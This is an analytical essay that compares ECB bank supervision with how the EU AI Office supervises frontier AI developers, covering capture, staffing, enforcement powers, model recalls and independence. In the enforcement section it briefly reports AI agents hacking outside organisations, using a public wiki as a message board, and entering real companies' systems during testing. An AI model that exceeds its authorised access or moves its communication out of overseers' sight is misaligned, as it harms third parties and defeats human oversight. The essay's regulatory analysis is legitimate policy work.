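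The ECB's Supervisory Board agreed on a reform in May 2024. Villeroy de Galhau explains that most banks would receive their decisions by the end of September instead of in December. If a bank's risks had not changed materially, the ECB could update its decision every two years. Teams would also use the escalation ladder more often when a bank left a problem unsolved for a long time.

The results visible by 2026 mainly concern speed. For example, the average on-site investigation became four weeks shorter within a year. This frees staff to work on harder questions, but it doesn't show that they are doing so. Better evidence would be how long serious findings stay open and how often a missed deadline now leads to a binding measure.

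### Too intrusive or too lenient

Some bankers told the experts that supervisors intruded on every part of the bank, important or not. They complained of large requests for information at short notice and long, uncoordinated lists of findings. The experts partly agreed, and advised supervisors to focus on fewer, more serious weaknesses.

The opposite worry is that simplification will weaken supervision. Under the multi-year approach, a team can spread its detailed checks of a bank over four years, or five for a small bank that gives little cause for concern. If a weakness develops just after a check, the team may not look closely at that area again for years unless routine monitoring reveals the problem. Similarly, updating decisions every two years is safe only if supervisors notice when a bank's risks change.

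Buch says the reform makes supervision more intrusive as well as more efficient, and warns strongly against relaxing it. Europe has avoided a major banking crisis since the ECB took over, so people may forget how much the last one cost. Buch calls this the "prevention paradox".

Both concerns are reasonable, and counting a supervisor's questions won't resolve either. One question that makes a bank abandon a bad plan may achieve more than fifty others. But the reform makes culture more important, because a system with fewer compulsory checks depends more on the people in it. Woods favours judgment and compares a good supervisor to a doctor who forms a diagnosis instead of working through a checklist, but still wants clear rules to protect against lapses in judgment.

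### How supervisors come to side with firms

Supervision that relies more on judgment is also more open to capture. Bennett's essay, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, distinguishes two kinds. Material capture works through personal gain, most famously when officials hope for a well-paid job at a firm they supervise. Cultural capture happens when officials who constantly meet a firm's staff adopt the staff's values and outlook. It can happen without corruption, and the official may not notice it.

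Bennett regards capture as one problem that close supervision makes worse. Supervisors decide what to investigate and how to respond, and they do much of this in secret because firms share sensitive information with them. Woods also considers the risk unusually high in banking. Supervisors and the bank's skilled executives both want the bank to stay healthy, so supervisors can easily come to share the executives' view of the facts.

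Cultural capture may be an even greater danger in AI. A developer's safety researchers may have studied with the official who examines their work, and they may read the same papers and worry about the same disasters. An official who rightly trusts the researchers may also trust the company too readily, even though other people there decide when to release a model.

Past employment does not always make someone lenient, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the developers of "gambling with our lives". If the AI Office excluded everyone who had worked for a developer, it would turn away some of the people most willing to challenge one.

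### Remedies for capture

Bennett quotes Wills's list of remedies. The table compares each remedy with the evidence from bank supervision covered earlier. Most of the studies were designed to answer other questions, so their support is indirect.

| Remedy | Evidence from banks | Likely difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move supervisors to another firm at least every five years | Haselmann and colleagues found larger increases in risk weights where teams included fewer Germans, but did not test rotation itself | Officials lose knowledge of the firm |
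| Do more of the work away from the firm | Unfavourable: US banks further from their supervisor's field office took more risk | Officials miss informal warnings |
| Make officials wait several years before joining a supervised firm | Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that hopes of a bank job made examiners lenient | Specialists may refuse to join the authority |
| Examine one topic at many firms | Favourable: comparisons exposed inconsistent risk estimates | All firms may share the same mistake |
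| Give several agencies overlapping duties | Mixed: federal examiners corrected lenient ratings, but state examiners partly reversed them | There are too few experts to staff two agencies |
| Have outsiders review the supervisor | The 2023 experts identified weaknesses and a reform followed | Suitable reviewers may also work with developers |
| Hire people with different views and appoint a devil's advocate | The German and American studies did not test this | Colleagues may treat the objections as a formality |

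Comparing firms has the best support and hardly any drawbacks, so the AI Office should do it from the start. The case for bringing in people from elsewhere is also fairly good, although the German result could reflect national loyalty more than familiarity with a particular bank.

The evidence for cooling-off periods is weaker than their popularity suggests. However, the examiners Agarwal studied mostly supervised small banks, and a frontier developer can offer a specialist a far bigger raise. A reasonable compromise might be a shorter ban that covers only companies the official has personally examined and leaves the rest of the industry open.

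### What rotation loses

An official who has followed a firm for years knows which managers give straight answers and which promised improvements never happened. Much of this knowledge is never written down. Bennett argues that a team could not build up such knowledge if its members moved between firms too often.

Suppose an official needs a year to learn how a firm works. That year takes up a fifth of a five-year posting but half of a two-year one. Staggering the postings also keeps experience on the team. If a ten-person team replaces two members a year, eight always have at least a year's experience, whereas replacing all ten every five years would periodically leave the team with only newcomers.

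Some knowledge about AI goes out of date faster than knowledge about banks, because developers replace their models so often. Knowing how a company handles warnings or treats internal critics should stay useful for longer. Rotating officials between companies may also achieve less in AI than in banking. An official who moves from supervising OpenAI to supervising Anthropic meets people with similar training and beliefs, some of whom have worked at both, and would know one competitor's secrets while questioning the other. The AI Office could instead keep a small core team on each developer and have a colleague from another team review its main conclusions.

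### How many people the AI Office has

McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, three days after Stan put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. The 38 may be a second group or largely the same team as the 36. In September, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) still reported that enforcement had begun with 36 officials.

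According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked for the same number in an open letter. In October, the Commission still faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

To grow from 36 to 160 by the end of 2030, the unit would have to add about 30 people a year and replace everyone who leaves. Money alone may not be enough, since Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own unit. Developers, other governments and organisations such as METR all want the same people. Wills doubts that governments will match the industry's pay, but thinks they can attract talented staff by offering public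 service and real authority over decisions. Slow procedures therefore also make staff harder to keep, because a specialist who accepted lower pay in order to influence developers will not stay long if the work is mostly filling in questionnaires.

### Staff per supervised firm

The ECB had 1,206 full-time posts in its supervisory departments at the time of the 2023 review, and national authorities contributed about 850 to the joint teams. Together they supervised 111 significant banks:

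(1,206 + 850) / 111 ≈ 18.5 staff per bank

The table compares this with the AI Office under different assumptions. The totals for 12 developers illustrate what would happen if more companies reached the frontier.

| Supervisor | Staff | Firms | Staff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB and joint teams | 2,056 | 111 | 18.5 |
| The same, with the ECB's 510 support staff | 2,566 | 111 | 23.1 |
| AI Office evaluation unit | 36 | 5 | 7.2 |
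| The same unit with more developers | 36 | 12 | 3.0 |
| The unit, if the 38 recruits are additional | 74 | 5 | 14.8 |
| Recommended staff for 2030 | 160 | 5 | 32.0 |
| Recommended staff with more developers | 160 | 12 | 13.3 |

The recommended number looks generous for five developers but fairly ordinary for 12. It would roughly match a proposal by ARI, an American advocacy group, for teams of 10 to 12 examiners inside each of the most important AI companies.

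The ratios are not a very reliable measure of how closely supervisors watch each firm. The ECB's figure includes inspectors, methodology specialists and people who oversee smaller banks, while the AI figure covers one unit and leaves out AI Office staff who handle legal or policy work. The ECB average also hides large differences between banks. In a group with subsidiaries in ten countries, 18 people might each know only a small part of the business.

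Some tasks hardly grow with the number of firms. Once the AI Office has built a good test for dangerous biological knowledge, the same specialists can use it on every developer's models. Seven people per developer may therefore accomplish more than one would expect. But bank supervisors can rely on audited accounts, standard reports and internal controls that banks have developed over decades, while the AI Office must still work out many of its methods.

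A supervisor can still be too small, whatever its methods. Woods mentions an allegation that as few as six people at the Bank of England worked directly on bank supervision during a 1970s crisis among smaller lenders. The Bank could no longer rely on informal influence, and Parliament gave it formal powers in 1979. The AI Office already has formal powers but may lack the staff to use them against several developers at once.

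### Habits that can start now

The AI Office can start asking awkward questions with fewer than 160 people. Bennett quotes one that US bank supervisors use, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" An official could ask this about any model release, and the answer might show that nobody had seriously considered delaying it. McNeil reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations, so officials can put such questions to people outside the legal and public affairs teams.

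The AI Office can also make escalation the default. Each serious finding would have a deadline, and if a developer missed it, the case would go to a senior official unless the team explained in writing why it should wait. This would avoid a weakness the experts found at the ECB, where lateness had no automatic consequence. It would also protect junior officials, who would no longer have to accuse a company of bad faith to get a superior's attention.

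Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar protection on Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished. They propose it for critics inside AI companies, but it would suit a supervisor too. An examiner could send a concern directly to the head of the AI Office, even if the team leader disagreed. Whoever reviews the warning should consider whether the examiner had good reasons at the time. If the AI Office punished every false alarm, staff would soon raise only the safest objections.

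Management also needs a way to tell whether these habits are working. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge, because a well-run company may fix a problem before anyone has to stop it. The AI Office could record how often its questions changed a developer's tests, safeguards or release plans. It should not make this number a target, since a developer could easily include a few weak proposals to give up later.

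### Judgment that takes years

Good judgment takes longer to acquire because supervisors develop it by seeing how cases turn out. A bank supervisor who doubted a property lender in 2005 knew within a few years whether the doubt was justified, but an AI supervisor who worries about a model may never find out, because a year without incidents is weak evidence that the worry was unfounded.

The AI Office can speed up some of this learning by recording predictions that it can check within months. For example, officials could write down their estimate of the chance that a developer's safety test result will hold before they repeat the test, or that a promised repair will be finished on time before they accept the promise. After 50 predictions, the AI Office would know which developers' assurances it had trusted too much. It could also see whether its staff were becoming too easily persuaded, though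 the exercise would not teach them to predict catastrophes.

The ECB moved from a detailed manual towards relying on its supervisors' judgment only after about ten years, although many of its first supervisors had long experience of banks. The AI Office has fewer firms to treat consistently and no national traditions to merge, so it can manage with a much shorter manual. It still needs to write down the reasons for its decisions, because new staff will have few experienced colleagues to learn from.

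Support from superiors also takes time to become credible. The AI Office can promise now to defend an official whose well-founded question angers a developer, but staff will believe it only after a company has complained to a European commissioner and the official has kept their job and stayed on the case.

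## Turning findings into binding orders

A supervisor who has found a problem at a bank still has to get the bank to fix it. The ECB does this partly by making riskier banks hold more capital, and partly through escalating steps, from sending a letter to closing the bank. The AI Act gives the Commission some gentle steps and some drastic ones, but few in between.

### From evidence to a score

The supervisory review covers a bank's business model, its governance and risk management, risks to its capital, and risks to its liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time). Supervisors score each of these and then give the bank an overall score from 1 (best) to 4. The consultancy iason describes the overall score as the supervisor's view of whether the bank is viable.

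Suppose a bank scores 2 for its business model, 3 for governance, 3 for capital risks and 2 for liquidity. The average is 2.5. The joint supervisory team might still give the bank an overall score of 3, because weak governance makes the bank's own figures less reliable and the other scores depend on those figures.

Oprica and Bobeică (2026), in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, found that supervisors do change the weights in this way, and that this smooths the final score. Smoothing protects a bank from a worse score after one bad year, but it can also delay when a real decline shows up in the score.

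### From a score to a capital requirement

The score helps determine the bank's individual capital requirement, which supervisors call the Pillar 2 requirement. It is a percentage of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a requirement of 2.25%:

€100 billion × 2.25% = €2.25 billion

The bank must hold this in addition to the 8% minimum that applies to every bank. Buffers and guidance are added on top of both. A bank may use its buffers in bad times, though this has consequences for the bank, and the guidance is not binding. The table assumes buffers of 3.5% and guidance of 1%, and leaves out the rules on which types of capital count towards each layer.

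| Layer | Amount | Running total | What happens if capital falls below the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General minimum | €8.00 billion | €8.00 billion | The bank may lose its licence |
| Individual requirement | €2.25 billion | €10.25 billion | The ECB can demand a recovery plan and restrict the bank's business |
| Buffers | €3.50 billion | €13.75 billion | Dividends and bonuses face automatic limits |
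| Guidance | €1.00 billion | €14.75 billion | Supervisors watch the bank more closely |

With €14 billion of capital, the bank misses only the guidance. If it lost €1 billion, it would have to limit its dividends, and if it lost €4 billion, it would breach its individual requirement.

The ECB can also raise the requirement in small amounts. An increase from 2.25% to 2.5% would require the example bank to raise another €250 million of capital or take less risk. If shareholders' money costs the bank 6 percentage points a year more than debt, the extra capital would add about €15 million a year to its costs until the ECB lowers the requirement again.

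The ECB (2025) reported that the average individual requirement for 2026 was about 2.1%, and that requirements and guidance together came to 15.6% of risk-weighted assets. For six banks, the requirement included a charge averaging 0.16 percentage points for lending to heavily indebted companies, so the ECB can use the requirement to target a particular risk. Artea bankas (2025), one of the smaller banks, announced a requirement of 2.55% and guidance of 1.75%.

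In practice, the requirement hardly changes. KPMG's *Reforming add-ons* counts 52 banks, around half of the total, whose requirement for 2026 was the same as the year before. Since 2020, a bank's requirement has changed by half a percentage point or more in only 12 cases, roughly one in fifty. The ECB (2026) kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 as well. Requirements may have been stable because banks' risks were, but a requirement that rarely changes can't give a bank much reason to fix problems quickly. The ECB has other tools for that.

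### The 2026 letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Most of the pressure on banks is informal. On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, the chair of the Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of all significant banks about cyberattacks using frontier AI models. New models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them, so banks have less time to fix a flaw before someone uses it.

According to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the letter required each bank to send its joint supervisory team an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. The plans had to cover six areas, including faster software repairs, better monitoring, the replacement of outdated systems and exercises simulating very fast attacks. The ECB would compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. It also postponed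 its annual IT questionnaire from September to February 2027 to free up the banks' specialists.

A letter like this has force because the ECB can follow it with a binding order if a bank's plan is weak. EU law on digital resilience already obliges banks to manage these risks. The ECB's published guides carry less weight. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) notes that the ECB has confirmed they create no obligations beyond the law. A bank that departs from a guide should not face a supervisory reaction for that reason alone.

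After a letter, the ECB usually makes a recommendation to an individual bank about a specific weakness, often following an inspection. If the bank still does not act, the ECB can adopt a binding decision with a deadline.

### Daily penalties over climate risk

The ECB's first penalties over climate risk show how long it can take to get from guidance to a payment. In 2020 the ECB published a guide saying it expected banks to assess how floods, droughts and the move away from fossil fuels might affect them. Many banks were slow, so it set deadlines and then issued binding decisions to some of those that lagged, under which they could be penalized for each further day of delay.

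In November 2025 the ECB imposed the first such penalty, €187,650 (about €2,900 a day), on the Spanish bank Abanca for 65 days of non-compliance in 2024. In early 2026 it imposed a penalty of about €7.6 million on Crédit Agricole for a similar failure.

The law limits these penalties to 5% of a bank's average daily turnover per day, for up to six months. They suit unfinished fixes because the bank can stop them by finishing the work. The sums were small for banks of this size, and bad publicity may have hurt more. The first penalty came five years after the guide, and in that time a frontier AI developer would replace its models several times. Scope Ratings expects the reform of the supervisory review to make binding orders and daily penalties more common.

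### Fines, managers and licences

A fine punishes a past breach, whether or not the bank has since corrected it. The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover, or twice the profit it made or the loss it avoided through the breach. In 2018 it fined Crédit Agricole €4.3 million for counting new shares as top-quality capital without first getting permission. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2020 because the ECB had not properly explained how it set the amount. The AI Office could easily make the same mistake with its first fine, since it has no earlier cases for comparison.

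Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, so the ECB also has powers over the people in charge. Under Article 16 of the SSM Regulation, it can remove directors who no longer meet the legal requirements for their position. In an emergency, it can also appoint administrators to run a bank. It appointed three at the Italian bank Carige in January 2019, after most of the board had resigned.

The ECB can also withdraw a bank's licence, as it did in March 2018 with Versobank in Estonia over serious breaches of anti-money-laundering rules.

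### When the ECB declares a bank failing

Closing a large bank overnight could leave households and companies unable to pay their bills. The EU therefore has a procedure called resolution, which keeps a failing bank's vital services going while its owners and creditors take the losses.

The ECB normally starts the procedure by declaring that a bank is failing or likely to fail, for instance because it will soon be unable to pay its debts. The Single Resolution Board, a separate EU authority, then checks whether a private solution exists and whether the public interest justifies stepping in. If there is no private solution and the public interest justifies it, the Board can sell the bank, move its essential business to a temporary bank or turn creditors' claims into shares. If there is no private solution but the public interest does not justify stepping in, the bank goes through ordinary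 insolvency.

On 6 June 2017, Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, was running out of cash after depositors withdrew their money, and the ECB declared it failing that evening. The Single Resolution Board sold it to Santander overnight for €1. Shareholders lost their entire investment, but the branches opened as usual in the morning. A bank's managers have more reason to take the ECB's last resort seriously when they know that using it won't cut off millions of customers.

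### Silicon Valley Bank

American supervisors had many similar tools in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, calls the bank almost a textbook example of one that needed close attention. He points out that it had quadrupled in size within a few years and served mainly technology companies and start-ups. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% for the industry.

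The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The rules let it leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion.

The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, concluded that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was and, when they did identify problems, had not made sure that the bank fixed them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors began preparing an informal agreement to commit the bank to repairs in August 2022, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

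Tarullo identifies another missed warning. When the bank's internal models gave unfavourable results for interest-rate and liquidity risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and its supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly.

On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

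Tarullo warns against reading too much into such cases. Reports on failed banks leave out the banks that supervisors saved, and decisions look worse in hindsight. The reports also leave unclear how much of the delay came from examiners and how much from the senior officials who reviewed their proposals. An extra capital charge like the ECB's would not necessarily have helped, since supervisors would first have had to recognise the danger from rising interest rates.

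### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse nearly collapsed in the same month, even though its supervisor, the Swiss authority FINMA, had intervened repeatedly. FINMA reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site inspections at the bank between 2018 and 2022. These produced 382 demands for improvement, and FINMA rated the risk as high or critical in 113 of them. Since 2012 it had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and issued nine reprimands.

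Credit Suisse continued to have scandals and losses, and its customers lost confidence in it. In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for its rival UBS to take it over.

FINMA blamed part of its lack of success on missing powers. It could not fine the bank, and it had no system for holding senior managers personally responsible for their areas. It has since asked for both. This explanation suits FINMA, which could have been stricter with the powers it had. In 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised FINMA for a concession that had made the bank's capital look stronger for years. Still, FINMA's record shows that a supervisor can send hundreds of demands and change little if the bank does not expect tougher action to follow.

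### Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act

Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restriction limits how the developer may offer the model in the EU. Withdrawal ends its supply there, and a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

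Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the developer of a systemic-risk model then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is quicker than a dispute, and the developer helps choose the remedy.

The Commission can demand that a developer reduce risks only after a model evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. If an official learned in an interview that a developer's monitoring was poor, the official would therefore need to evaluate the model before ordering better monitoring under this power. The wording on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't include this condition, though any measure must be necessary and appropriate.

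Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion of turnover, the limit is €600 million. For one with €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the limit is €15 million, or 15% of turnover.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has moved up these steps slowly but talked about the highest ones early. In August it sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers. Mätzler notes that these were titled "Simple request for information". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that most recipients were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

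The Commission's tone changed on 11 September. When a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. At about the same time, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

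In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

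Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and could open them in December or January. The Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it has therefore fined no developer and has not publicly ordered one to change a model.

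Legal doubt is one reason for caution, because the Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such failures. The same question arises for Google, whose Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

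A late incident report might be easier to prove than poor risk assessment, because the evidence is mostly dates. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI publicly confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Cornelißen cites a report that the company's leaders had known weeks earlier. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. A fine for lateness would still depend on whether the Act covers the incident.

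### What is missing between a request and a recall

The table compares the steps available for banks with those for general-purpose AI models.

| Purpose | Banks | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Early pressure | Letters and recommendations | Dialogue and requests for information |
| Binding repairs | Decisions with deadlines | Binding commitments, or risk reduction after an evaluation |
| A charge that rises with risk | Extra capital | None |
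| Pressure for each day of delay | Daily penalties | None in Article 101 as adopted |
| Punishment of a past breach | Fine of up to 10% of turnover, or twice the profit from the breach | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Change of management | Removal of directors | None |
| End of the activity | Loss of licence | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Continued service | Resolution | None |

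American bank supervisors once had a much larger gap in their powers. Tarullo recounts that an 1863 law let the federal supervisor close a national bank that broke the rules but gave it hardly any milder remedy. Closing a bank could deprive a town of credit, so the supervisor often tolerated breaches. Congress filled the gap over the next century or so. In 1966 it let supervisors remove a bank's managers and order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, and in 1978 it added fines.

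The AI Office has more options than the American supervisor of 1863 had, because it can impose fines and can restrict a model without withdrawing it. It could ask a developer to switch off a model's ability to act alone on the internet, or to offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. Such restrictions are the closest the Act comes to a middle step. But the Office has to justify each one separately, whereas a bank already has a capital requirement and the ECB only has to change the number.

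### Substitutes for extra capital

A capital charge works because a supervisor can't measure a bank's chance of failing, as Tarullo explains, but can measure a proxy for it, the capital the bank holds against its loans. AI has no accepted equivalent, though Mehta's compute-at-risk score might one day provide one. Setting money aside would also do less good in AI, since it would compensate some victims of an accident but wouldn't stop someone from using a model to help build a weapon.

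A daily penalty would be the simplest addition. The EU's law on online platforms already allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a developer with €20 billion of turnover:

(€20 billion / 365) × 5% ≈ €2.7 million a day

After a month the developer would owe about €82 million. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2026 would also set daily penalties, of up to $250,000 per violation. Over a month, that comes to $7.5 million for one violation, which a leading developer would barely notice. A percentage of turnover is therefore the better basis, but the EU would have to amend the AI Act to introduce it. A penalty also works only when the developer knows exactly what it has to fix.

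Supervisors could also delay a model's release when its developer is late in fixing serious findings. A developer might have to wait 20 days between finishing its safety tests and releasing a model, plus ten days for each serious finding it had failed to fix by the deadline. With three overdue findings, the wait would be 50 days. In a fast-moving market, this could matter more to a developer than a fine, and the extra days would give outsiders more time to check the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related proposal, that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it.

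The Commission could try this without a new law if a developer offered it as a commitment under Article 93. A developer facing a formal investigation might well prefer a predictable delay to a dispute over a recall. But the developer has to agree. A delay before release also does not affect models that the company uses only internally, which accounted for most of the activity in OpenAI's July incident.

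A deposit would be the closest equivalent to a bank capital requirement. The developer would pay a fixed sum into a blocked account for each overdue finding and get it back after fixing the problem, so the cost would rise with the number of unsolved problems. Unlike a capital requirement, the sum would be arbitrary, and a company with rich investors might leave the money there. Developers might also dispute every finding to avoid paying, which would take up officials' time.

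### Keeping services running after a recall

Recalling a widely used model could interrupt hospitals, public offices and thousands of companies that have built products on it. Both the Commission and the developer would know this, so the threat of withdrawal becomes less believable as more people depend on the model. Large banks posed the same problem before resolution existed.

Bank resolution can't simply be copied for AI developers. When Santander took over Banco Popular, customers kept their accounts because the problem was Banco Popular's finances. If the problem is an AI model, another company that took it over would be running the same dangerous model. A transfer would make sense only if the model was acceptable and its developer had failed at something else, such as security or monitoring. Even then, few companies would have the computing power and staff to take over quickly.

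Going back to an older model is more realistic. The AI Office could ask each developer to keep an earlier version ready, list the customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous, and state how quickly it could move them to that version. Banks already prepare similar plans for their own failure. But the older version might have the same fault, especially if the developer trained both similarly. Customers could also arrange a second supplier, but if a recall sent them all to the same competitor at once, that competitor might not have enough capacity.

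Cornelißen advises companies that build on these models to test a second supplier at least once before they need it, and cites the American restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as a warning of how fast access can disappear. The AI Office could make such a test a regular exercise, in which a developer moves a small share of its traffic to the fallback for an hour and reports what stopped working. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop a system as unproven until somebody has used or tested that power.

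Authorities may not use a plan even when they have one. The Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but chose the sale to UBS, partly because they feared that resolution would alarm markets already under strain. Officials facing their first recall of a major AI model would probably also look for a less drastic option, such as restricting its riskiest functions while the developer works on fixing it.

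No fallback plan would help with a model whose weights anyone can download. The Commission could stop the developer from offering it in the EU, but the copies on other people's computers would keep running.

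## Independence, legal basis and funding

A supervisor that can close a bank or recall an AI model will face pressure not to. The ECB is strongly protected against it, because the banks it supervises pay its costs and the EU treaties forbid governments to give it instructions. The AI Office has neither protection. It is a department of the European Commission, which also proposes laws and negotiates trade with the countries where most frontier developers are based. Several authors want to move its work to an independent agency, but EU law limits how much judgment such an agency may use.

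### The ECB's place in the treaties

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the ECB from taking instructions from any government or EU institution. Governments also promise not to try to influence the ECB's decision-makers. The ban was meant mainly to protect decisions on interest rates, which governments like to keep low before elections, but the SSM Regulation repeats it for supervision. The chair of the Supervisory Board serves a single five-year term. The Council, the EU body in which national governments vote, can end it early only for serious misconduct or if the chair no longer meets the conditions for the job.

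The ECB's supervisory role rests on Article 127(6), which lets the Council give it "specific tasks" in supervising banks and other financial institutions, except insurers, if every government agrees. The need for unanimity made these tasks hard to confer, but it now protects them, since governments would need the same unanimity to take them away. Because AI developers are not financial institutions, the article also rules out the simplest way of giving AI supervision the same independence, which would be to let the ECB do it.

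Independence is easiest to justify when officials only apply technical rules, but bank supervisors do much more. Goldmann reports in *The Case for Intra-executive Accountability in the Banking Union* that many observers think the ECB's wide powers undermine this justification. The dispute first became acute in the case of Baden-Württemberg's development bank.

### How banks pay for their supervision

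Every supervised bank pays the ECB an annual fee. According to the ECB's *Total annual fees*, the fees totalled €690.0 million for 2025, of which significant banks paid €659.1 million. This was €9.5 million more than in 2024, partly because of an EU-wide stress test and new duties on digital resilience. National supervisors can also charge their own fees.

The ECB works out its costs first and then divides them among the banks. Under the method in the ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?*, significant banks split 10% of their category's total equally as a minimum fee, although those with assets of €10 billion or less pay only half of it. They share the rest according to their total assets and total risk exposure. For 2025 there were 113 fee payers in this category, so the full minimum fee was:

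€659.1 million × 10% / 113 ≈ €583,000

Nine small banks paid half the fixed part of the fee, which left about €596 million to divide by size and risk. A bank with 1% of the category's assets (€249 billion) and 1% of its risk exposure (€79 billion) would owe €5.96 million of that. With the fixed part added, its fee would be about €6.5 million, or €26 per €1 million of assets. A bank with €5 billion of assets and a matching share of the risk would owe about €411,000, or €82 per €1 million. The smallest banks therefore pay the most relative to their size, though the charge is below 0.01% of their assets.

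The Governing Council controls the ECB's budget, so no parliament or finance ministry can cut it in response to an unwelcome decision. The Council sets the total each year in a formal act, such as *Decision (EU) 2025/507 of the European Central Bank* (2025). The ECB also loses no income when a bank leaves the system, because the remaining banks share the same costs. A supervisor whose income depended on keeping particular firms would have a reason to please them. The drawback is that nobody outside the ECB has to approve its spending.

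### Supervision and interest rates in one institution

The ECB has a possible conflict of interest because it supervises banks while also setting interest rates and lending to banks. It might keep rates low to help a weak bank it supervises, or be lenient with a bank that owes it money. EU law therefore separates supervision from monetary policy. Each function has its own staff, and officials on one side can get confidential information from the other only if they need it for their work. For supervisors' assessments or data on named banks, they also need the approval of the ECB's Executive Board.

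The separation between monetary policy and supervision has exceptions. The ECB reports that in 2025, because of geopolitical tensions, it used an emergency provision to let the two sides share information for a limited time. The Governing Council also has the final say on both interest rates and supervision.

### Parliament, auditors, reviewers and courts

Article 20 of the SSM Regulation makes the ECB accountable to the European Parliament and the Council for its supervision, as the ECB's *Our accountability framework* explains. In 2025 the chair of the Supervisory Board attended three regular public hearings in Parliament, answered six written questions from MEPs and met the euro area's finance ministers twice.

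The European Parliament can question the ECB but can do little about the answers. *Can the European Parliament make the European Central Bank accountable?* notes that the ECB must reply to written questions within five weeks, but that Parliament cannot punish it by changing its supervisory powers, because only governments can change them. In *Holding the supervisor to account*, Maricut-Akbik examined the first four and a half years of ECB supervision and found that members of Parliament had a poor record of asking relevant questions.

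The European Court of Auditors, which the ECB's *Accountability* names alongside Parliament and the Council, examines how efficiently the ECB supervises banks. The Court's 2016 audit revealed that the ECB depended on national staff.

Banks can take their objections to the Administrative Board of Review, a panel of outside experts that re-examines ECB decisions. The Board completed 44 opinions between 2014 and 2025. It found the request inadmissible in eight, proposed keeping the substance of the decision in 24, proposed changes or better reasoning in ten, and proposed scrapping the decision in only two. In 2025 the ECB took 2,549 decisions on individual banks. The Board heard five cases that year and sided with the ECB in all of them.

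These figures could mean that the ECB's decisions are sound or that the board is reluctant to contradict it. The cases where the board asked for better reasoning may have been the most useful, since a court later annulled the ECB's fine against Crédit Agricole because it was poorly reasoned. Only the EU courts can annul a decision against the ECB's will, and the Fininvest case took them nearly eight years.

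### A supervisor inside the Commission

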